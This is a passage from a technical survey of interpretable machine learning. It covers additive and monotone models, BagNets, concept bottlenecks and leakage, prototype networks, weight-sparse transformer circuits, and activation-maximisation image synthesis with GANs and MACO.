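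| Exactly one | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.15, and adding *a* changes nothing. LIME produces the same formulas when it weights all masks equally, but there they are a faulty explanation of a correct model. Here, the curves describe the additive model perfectly, but the model gets the task wrong.

Designers can reduce the error by adding functions of two inputs, which a person can read as a heat map. Caruana's pneumonia model includes some of these pairs. A single term for b and c makes both fits exact. If the slopes stay at 0.3, the term for P is +0.15 when b and c are both present or both absent and −0.15 otherwise, and the signs are reversed for Q. The designer could equally set P's slopes for b and c to zero and put the whole effect, 0.6bc, in the pair term. The predictions would be identical but the curves would look different,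 so the reader needs to know which convention the designer used. Adult's 90 inputs form 4,005 pairs, so a readable model can include only a few.

Even without pairs, curves can be misleading when inputs are correlated. When two inputs always agree, like u and w in the earlier example, an additive model can use u alone and lose no accuracy. A flat curve for w then shows only that this model doesn't use w, which may still matter in the world.

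### Whether readability costs accuracy

According to Nautilus, David Gunning of DARPA, the American defence research agency, presented a chart of machine-learning methods in 2016. Deep networks were the most accurate and the least understandable, and decision trees were at the other end. The chart reflects a common belief that designers have to trade accuracy against understandability.

In her 2019 essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table and the data is carefully prepared. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, and some are likely to be interpretable. She considers explaining an opaque model afterwards a poor substitute, because the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it always agreed with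 the model, one could use it instead.

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, had made the opposing case in 2015. Lipton wrote that one purpose of machine learning is to learn from more features than a person could consciously account for, and that requiring such models to be readable could limit them. Lipton also noted that researchers don't agree on what interpretability means, which makes it hard to plot on a chart.

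Gupta and colleagues' experiments support part of each position. A linear model, the easiest kind to interpret, was 15 points less accurate than the lattice at matching businesses, but only 1.5 points less accurate at matching advertisements. The researchers attribute the larger gap to interactions between the business inputs. For example, two pizza places at one address may be different businesses if one closed and the other opened, while two Starbucks cafes on the same street are separate despite sharing a name. The lattice can express such combinations and was about as accurate as a random forest in both tasks. However, it is not always easy to interpret, since few people would study all 65,536 corners of the largest model described above, even though each has a clear meaning.

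Gupta and colleagues suspect that accuracy suffers when the simpler structure is a poor model of the truth, and results from the toy models support this. An additive model loses no accuracy when the true effects are additive, but it is off by 0.15 on P and Q. A constraint that holds for the true function can even improve accuracy. When Krasnov and colleagues trained networks to reproduce random increasing functions of four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 with the monotone constraint and 105 without it, although an error that large mainly reflects how badly the unconstrained network overfitted.

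Designers sometimes knowingly accept a loss. Nolte and colleagues built their monotone network for LHCb, an experiment at the CERN particle-physics laboratory, which uses it to decide in real time which collisions to record. An unconstrained network rejected some particles that had travelled unusually far before decaying, which physicists especially want to keep. The monotone network kept them but lost a few percent of the particles overall.

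Most of this evidence comes from tables of named quantities, where Rudin's case is strongest. For a photograph, nobody can say in advance that a brighter pixel should raise the "cat" score, so a constraint has to apply to something the network computes from the pixels. Liu and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits by passing each image through two units and requiring each unit to favour one digit and count against the other. In the examples they show, deleting the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for a unit made a 2 look like a 7, while the same deletion in an unconstrained network left the digit recognisable. The constraint fixes which digit each unit favours, but the layers that compute the units are unconstrained, so it still takes experiments to find out what in the image activates them.

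## Training networks with local, concept or sparsity constraints

For photographs and text, designers constrain the information available to a network or how it computes, rather than the direction of each input's effect. Comparing the constrained network with an ordinary one shows what the task requires, but not necessarily what the ordinary network uses.

### Seeing only small patches

To find out how much a classifier needs to know about the layout of a photograph, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use it. Their BagNets work in three steps:

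1. Score every class for each small square patch of the picture separately.
2. Average each class's scores over all the patches.
3. Convert the averages to probabilities.

A BagNet is an additive model whose inputs are image patches. The evidence a patch adds does not depend on the rest of the image, so a picture of five loose wheels would give stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

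Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pictures are 224 pixels wide. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

| Classifier | Largest region it can analyse as a whole | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of this kind before deep learning | Small local features | 75% |
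| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.6% of the picture | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 2.2% of the picture | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary deep network | The whole picture | 90.1% |

The 17-pixel version matches AlexNet. Most of this task, then, doesn't require knowing how the parts of an object fit together.

Because each patch has its own score, researchers can list the patches that contribute most to a class. For the tench, a fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not outside it.

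Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They covered separate image patches, first one at a time and then all at once, and measured how much a class's score dropped. In a BagNet, the individual drops add up to the joint drop as long as the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

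In another test, they covered the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet scored highest, about an eighth of the picture. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 for VGG-16 and to 0.37 for ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Covering the squares chosen by any of four attribution methods with access to the tested network's internals had less effect. BagNets and ordinary networks seem to depend on many of the same regions, although part of the drop may be a reaction to unfamiliar, partly covered pictures. Both tests suggest that a BagNet is a fair model of VGG-16 but a poorer model of its more accurate successors.

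### Answering through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network describe an input in terms that people have chosen before it answers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The first stage of the network predicts the concepts from the image, and the second predicts the answer from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the stages:

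- Independent: train the first stage to predict the concepts, and train the second separately on the true concepts.
- Sequential: train the first stage, then train the second on the first stage's predictions.
- Joint: train both at once to minimise (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

A small λ gives priority to the answer, and a λ of zero gives an ordinary network.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
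|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The constraint did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. With sequential training, the bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The constraint reduced accuracy on birds, but joint training recovered most of the loss.

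A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent version did best, since its second stage had learned from true concepts.

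In a joint model with a λ of 0.01, correcting the predicted concepts to their true values slightly increased the error. The predicted values no longer matched the concepts closely, and the second stage had learned to use them as they were.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

Concept scores can also contain information unrelated to their labels, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. They trained a first stage to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed, so both concepts were false for every image. A second stage then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. Without leakage, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

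The scores are probabilities, and even very low probabilities differ. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it will probably get a higher "is a 4" score, and the second stage can learn from such differences. Training the first stage without reference to the final task does not prevent this, since Mahinpei and colleagues trained it that way and the second stage still learned from the differences.

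Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the network labels for only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the network reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third. Anyone who assumed that each score reflected only its labeled concept would have misjudged how much each concept mattered.

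Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces leakage but does not remove it, because a modest number of yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, can together reveal a lot about an image. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty for this extra information.

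Information theory gives a way to measure leakage. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's score for it and Y the correct answer, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. Accuracy is no substitute for this measurement. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

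A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured four designs, with one training run each. A standard bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052, and a design called ECBM had 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores do not explain its answers.

### Comparing the input with stored examples

Prototype networks replace named concepts with examples. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, or stored patches from training pictures. It identifies a bird by adding up the evidence from these similarities. For one prototype, the most similar patches in the dataset were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. ProtoPNet was somewhat less accurate than the best classifiers of its time.

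ProtoPNet's explanations have the form "this part looks like that part", but the network compares lists of activations, not pictures. Brendel and Bethge had already pointed out that two images with similar activations need not share any feature a person would recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in practice in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showing that specially designed noise and JPEG compression artifacts could both mislead ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

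Even a sensible match can be ambiguous, because the bird's head may match in colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) scored prototypes on five such characteristics and found one prototype for which hue mattered more than shape. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks share a weakness because they constrain the step that leads to the answer but leave earlier layers free to learn any features.

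### Training for stability

A different constraint requires the network's answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. During training, a program searches for the small change to each picture that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. In symbols, training minimises the average over all pictures x of

max error(x + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

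Training a network to keep its output stable when the input changes by up to ε prevents it from relying on faint patterns that such a change could erase. In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT found that this training also makes a network's internal features look more like the ones people use. They adjusted the pixels of one image until the network's final hidden layer responded as it did to a second image. The result resembled the second image when the network was stable, but with an ordinary network it still looked much like the first, even though the activations matched. Stable networks also have gradients that follow the outlines of objects instead of looking like noise, and images synthesised to excite their units are easier to recognise.

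Stable networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. The contrast between the two kinds of network also suggests that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns people do not notice, so a recognisable picture from a stable network may be a poor guide to how an ordinary one works.

### Language models with most weights at zero

The most detailed work of this kind concerns transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. Each position in the list is a channel. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, and the layers between them contain ordinary units.

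In most transformers, a unit connects to thousands of channels, which makes its role hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which each unit has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and lowered the number allowed to be nonzero over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations, though less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at a time.

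These models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They did this in four steps:

1. Choose a task with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote.
2. Give every node, meaning a unit or a place where a layer reads or writes a channel, an on/off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text.
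3. Search for the settings that perform the task with the fewest nodes on. The target error, 0.15, corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.
4. Count the remaining edges, which are the nonzero weights between the nodes left on.

The search resembles Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but it removes parts of the network rather than regions of a picture, replacing their activations with average values. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense, unconstrained model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was also necessary by switching off only its nodes, and performance on the task collapsed.

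The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and nine edges. Suppose the model has to finish a string that opened with a single quote. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quote. A second unit is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention step in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
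3. It copies the second unit's value, here negative, to the end of the string, which makes a single quote the more likely next token.

These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The circuits for other tasks were harder to explain. The one that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. Each of the three circuits they examined by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

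Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply dense matrices. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

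### Whether the circuits describe the model

A circuit can perform a task without being the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. But the search for circuits could also find them for tasks the model had never learned, because choosing which nodes to switch off can create a behaviour, much as training does. One nonsense task was to continue a sentence with "when" if it began with a woman's name and with "is" if it began with a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.

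A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. In those sentences, a model can predict the pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model also answered 81% of same-gender sentences correctly, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that met the target error followed that rule and failed on almost every same-gender sentence.

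Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and that these results provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for where the weight matters, for example near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test the rule on new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, which must undo at least 75% of the effect of zeroing it. Restoring the weight everywhere else must undo at most 25%, and the rule must apply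 to no more than half the text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text, and the sparse one has over six times the other's share of explainable weights. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

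### Language models with a concept layer

Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these bottlenecks often reduce accuracy because a fixed list of concepts leaves out information the task needs. The largest such model discussed here is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights and was released by the company Guide Labs in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

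They first needed a list of concepts large enough for general text. They extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens with them. The concept layer sits just before the model's output, where the score of each possible token is a sum:

token score = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else.

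The second term keeps the information that no named concept covers. Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much each concept added to a token's score and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), suggests that such adjustments could replace thousands of safety training examples.

Steerling also learns by filling in masked tokens, so removing tokens to see which ones matter does not give it off-distribution inputs.

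To measure how the constraint affected performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation. The layer caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling itself came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

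These results count against the view that making models readable must reduce performance more as they grow. But the exact sum covers only the last step. The concept layer holds 4% of the weights, and an ordinary transformer does most of the computation that determines which concepts apply. A forum post about Steerling-8B objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its output. The design rules out the simplest form of this problem, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score. Leakage is still possible, because a concept labelled "medicine" could affect the score through information unrelated to medicine.

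### From constrained networks to ordinary ones

The central objection to studying BagNets or sparse transformers is that they may work differently from the networks people commonly use, and some constrained networks clearly do. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of place, and in the test they shuffled the places. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The bottleneck relied less on backgrounds because species from many different places share concepts such as black wings. It was the better classifier here, but someone studying it to understand the ordinary network would have underestimated how much the ordinary network depends on backgrounds.

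Similar results are only weak evidence that two networks work alike. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens that give sparse and dense models trouble overlap about as much as they do for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But when Chlenski and colleagues compared open and closed language models, the models agreed on many answers while relying on different sentences.

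A better test is to predict a new failure from the constrained network and look for it in the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues did this with the bracket circuit, which determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The sparse model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, though a different mechanism could have caused their failure.

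Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with bridges, which are small translators between its activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer. They trained both to keep the combined system working when a calculation began in one model and ended in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second example, a similar change made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

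Both examples use a four-layer dense model and signals that the researchers picked by hand. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain a leading model completely this way. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuits recur, or bridging a large model only on texts that involve a behaviour such as deception. The second plan would need much less computation, but Drori's same-gender sentences show that a circuit can fail badly just outside the texts used to find it.

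## Generating images that excite a chosen unit

Activation maximisation searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit. Unlike training under a constraint, it leaves the network unchanged. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, hoping it would help people understand "the nature of the functions learned by the network" (quoted in *Don't trust your eyes*, 2023).

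One could also look through a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. But if one of them shows a lawn mower on grass, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. If a search that starts from random static produces a picture with grass, that is stronger evidence that the grass matters.

### Changing one pixel at a time

Each step of the search follows the gradient of the unit's activation a with respect to the pixels of an image x:

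x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses this rule, and notes that it may find only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were among the first to apply the method to a classifier of ImageNet photographs. They maximised the raw class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. They did this instead of maximising the probability computed from the scores because that probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

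Without a penalty, the search usually produces an image that looks like static, as it did for Yosinski and colleagues. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 numbers. If raising or lowering each number by one level adds 0.001 to the activation, changing all of them adds about 155, as long as each number's effect stays roughly the same. Many tiny, unrelated changes can therefore raise the activation more easily than drawing an object would.

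To make the images look more natural, researchers penalised features such as extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Others blurred the image a little at every step, or randomly shifted and rotated it so that the result could not depend on exact positions. According to a survey of these methods, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), these measures make small areas look natural but not the whole image. An image for "bell pepper" might contain pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. The image alone doesn't show whether the network has learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or whether the search has trouble assembling a whole pepper because it changes pixels separately.

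Penalties can also hide what the unit responds to. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, point out that blurring suppresses real edges along with noise. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues more generally that choosing a penalty is already part of interpreting the network.

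### How a GAN learns to make realistic images

Instead of writing rules for what a natural image looks like, one can train a network to produce such images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, did this by training two networks against each other. The generator G turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and estimates the probability that it is real. Both are trained on one quantity,

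V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes.

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude images so easily that the second term of V gives the generator almost no gradient, so in practice the generator is trained to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

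For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

p(real) / [p(real) + p(generated)],

where the two terms are how common an image is among real and generated images. If a kind of image is twice as common among the real ones, the output is 2/3. If the generator reproduces the real images' distribution exactly, the output is 1/2 everywhere, and no discriminator can do better than guessing.

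Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks can represent any function and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for this convergence do not hold for real networks. One common failure is that the generator makes nearly the same image from many different codes, which matters a lot when trying to find everything a unit responds to.

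### Searching over codes instead of pixels

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, combined activation maximisation with a generator. The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, who had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a hidden layer. Its latent code is therefore a list of 4,096 activations from CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, instead of random numbers. Its training loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

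- Pixel error: the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original photograph.
- Feature error: the squared difference between their activations in a fixed network.
- Adversarial loss: −log D(G(y)), where y is the code. It is large when the discriminator recognises the reconstruction as generated.

The generator needs an adversarial loss because a code does not record the position of every detail. Training on pixel error alone makes the generator average over the possible positions, which blurs the image. Feature error alone allows unnatural patterns that happen to produce the right activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that adversarial training selects the most realistic of the possible images.

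To find a unit's preferred input, Nguyen and colleagues kept the weights of both the generator and the studied network fixed and changed only the code:

1. Start with a random code and let the generator make an image from it.
2. Run the studied network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation back through the studied network and the generator to the code.
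4. Move the code a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat.

If Φ is the unit's activation, the search looks for the code y that maximises

Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

The penalty on the code's length is small (λ = 0.005). Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code between zero and an upper limit based on its usual range for real photographs, which improved the images considerably. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the search can move or reshape a whole object. Codes from earlier layers, where each number describes only a small area, produced images of repeated fragments.

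The resulting images were much more realistic than earlier ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

### What the images showed

Some of the most useful results concern hidden units, which have no class label to indicate their role. Another team had used occlusion to find the regions of photographs that excited each hidden unit of a scene classifier, and asked people to name what those regions had in common. The generated images mostly showed the same features that people had named. For one unit that responded to television screens, the images also showed people on television.

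Other generated images led to predictions that researchers could test on real inputs. Nguyen and colleagues generated videos for a network that recognises human activities, but the frames did not follow on from one another. They then shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the network's answers hardly changed. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a similar case with a network that writes captions. When they searched for images that would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. The network also mentioned a bird in a real photograph after they had edited the bird out. These tests on real inputs are stronger evidence than the generated images because they do not depend on the generator.

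Training a generator takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether one generator, trained on ImageNet photographs and CaffeNet's activations, would work for other networks.

| Studied network | Difference from CaffeNet | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of 205 kinds of scene | Nearly the same design, different photographs | Clear |
| Classifier of 101 human activities | Modified design, trained on video frames | Recognisable but less sharp |
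| GoogLeNet | 22 layers, same photographs | Less realistic |
| ResNet | 50 layers, same photographs | Less realistic still |

The generator transferred better to new photographs than to new network designs. A poor image for a ResNet unit may therefore mean only that the generator works poorly with ResNet or that the gradient weakens across 50 layers, so these images are not a sound basis for comparing networks. According to the 2019 survey, two teams of neuroscientists also used such generators to find images that excite neurons in living macaques. Some of the images resembled monkeys and nurses that the animals often met.

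### Many preferred inputs instead of one

Searches from different random codes often ended in nearly the same image. For the "cardoon" unit, named for a thistle-like plant, they kept producing a close-up against a green background, much like the nine photographs that excited it most. Other photographs of cardoons varied far more. An earlier method, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), started each search from the average of a group of similar photographs to increase variety.

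Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, published at a conference in 2017, changed the goal from finding a maximum to drawing samples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a class is proportional to

p(image) × p(class | image).

The first factor favours realistic images and the second favours images that the studied network assigns to the class. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum, which gives this rule for updating a code h:

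h ← h + ε₁ × (R(h) − h) + ε₂ × ∂ log p(class | G(h))/∂h + noise of size ε₃.

The realism term moves the code h toward R(h), a version more typical of real photographs. In the best variant, the program computes R(h) by generating an image from h and turning that image back into a code. The target term raises the class's probability, and the noise is meant to help the search explore.

The noise mattered very little. The best results came with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, and more noise usually made the images worse. Without the realism term, a search for "planetarium" stayed with one building. A small amount of the term led the search from one planetarium to another, and too much produced generic images of no particular class. The formula suggests that the search moves between planetariums because the gradient of the class's log probability approaches zero as the probability approaches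 one. The target term then has almost no effect, and the realism term can move the code to a different image of the same class.

Using the probability also makes the images more selective. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to produce an image that excites the "impala" unit too, because the two antelopes look alike. The probability depends on other classes. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided it for that reason, but the dependence helps show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

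Generated samples showed that a hidden unit in AlexNet already known to respond to faces also responded to dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. The houses suggest where the unit might respond by mistake, and a single preferred image would not have revealed them. The samples were still less varied than real photographs, with an average similarity between images of the same class of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for photographs.

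The toy models P = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6bc and Q = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6max(b, c) show why it is useful to find varied inputs. Both reach their highest score, 0.9, at (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 1), so a search that returns only this input cannot distinguish them. This is the only maximum for P, but Q also reaches 0.9 at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The complete list of best inputs shows that Q needs only one of b and c.

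Models with the same maxima can still differ. The additive model 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3c has the same single maximum as P but depends less on c. Sampling inputs by Bayes' rule distinguishes the two models. If all eight inputs are equally common and we treat the score as a probability, inputs with exactly one of b and c make up 29% of the samples for P, 50% for the additive model and 62% for Q. These differences come partly from low-scoring inputs. Nguyen and colleagues discarded samples with a probability below 0.97 before displaying them, and a similarly strict cut-off here would leave only the maxima.

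### Detail that comes from the generator

The main problem with these methods is that a strong generator adds realistic details whether or not the unit needs them. Suppose beaks and feathers always appear together in the training images, and a unit responds only to beaks. The generator would produce both or neither, so the unit's preferred image would contain feathers even though the unit ignores them. The method also couldn't distinguish this unit from one that responds only when both are present.

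Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much the generator shaped their images. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered copies. For the altered copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurry images for the units trained on altered classes, and mostly normal images for the others. They also moved the few photographs that showed a whole school bus into a separate class and retrained. The generator then produced whole buses for the new class's unit, which it had not done for the original unit.

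These tests show that the generator can produce unnatural images when such images strongly activate a unit. They provide much less evidence about units whose activation doesn't depend on a particular detail. A network that has to separate intact birds from cut-up birds must use the arrangement of the parts, so that arrangement affects its units. An ordinary classifier never has to make that distinction, yet Nguyen and colleagues took the coherent objects in their images as evidence that ordinary classifiers learn overall structure. The BagNets described earlier, which add up evidence from small patches, would provide a sharper test. If the generator drew a complete, well-proportioned bird for a BagNet's unit, the proportions could not have come from the BagNet.

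The 2019 survey acknowledges that it is unclear whether a feature in an image comes from the generator, the studied network or both. One can find the source of a single detail by changing it in real photographs and measuring the unit's activation, as with the bird and the branch.

### Synthesis without a generator

Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two contributions, so their method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), uses no generator. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Static has too much strength in the fine, rapidly varying waves, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs. It searches only over the phases, which carry most of the information people use to recognise objects. During the search it also adds noise and crops the image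 at random.

To test whether the images reflected more than the quirks of a single network, Fel and colleagues ran them through six other classifiers. VGG16 recognised the intended class in 90% of the images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% of those made with an older Fourier method. For images made for ViT, an image-classifying transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%.

Here too, more natural-looking images excite the unit less. In a test on a related network, images made with the cropping and noise scored about 5 on average for the target unit, while images made without them scored 11.7 but looked less natural. Fel and colleagues also warn that revealing a shortcut may require an image with magnitudes unlike those of natural photographs, which MACO cannot produce. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to a single decision by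 generating an image that excites all the units that contributed to it.

On large modern networks, MACO often fills the image with repeated patterns. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) attributes this repetition to maximisation itself, since a second copy of a feature can raise the activation further. It matches reference images instead of maximising. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class, and for a hidden unit they are the photograph patches that excite it most. VITAL sorts the activations in several layers by size, for both the new image and the references, and adjusts the new image until the sorted lists agree. A feature then appears about as often as it does in the references.

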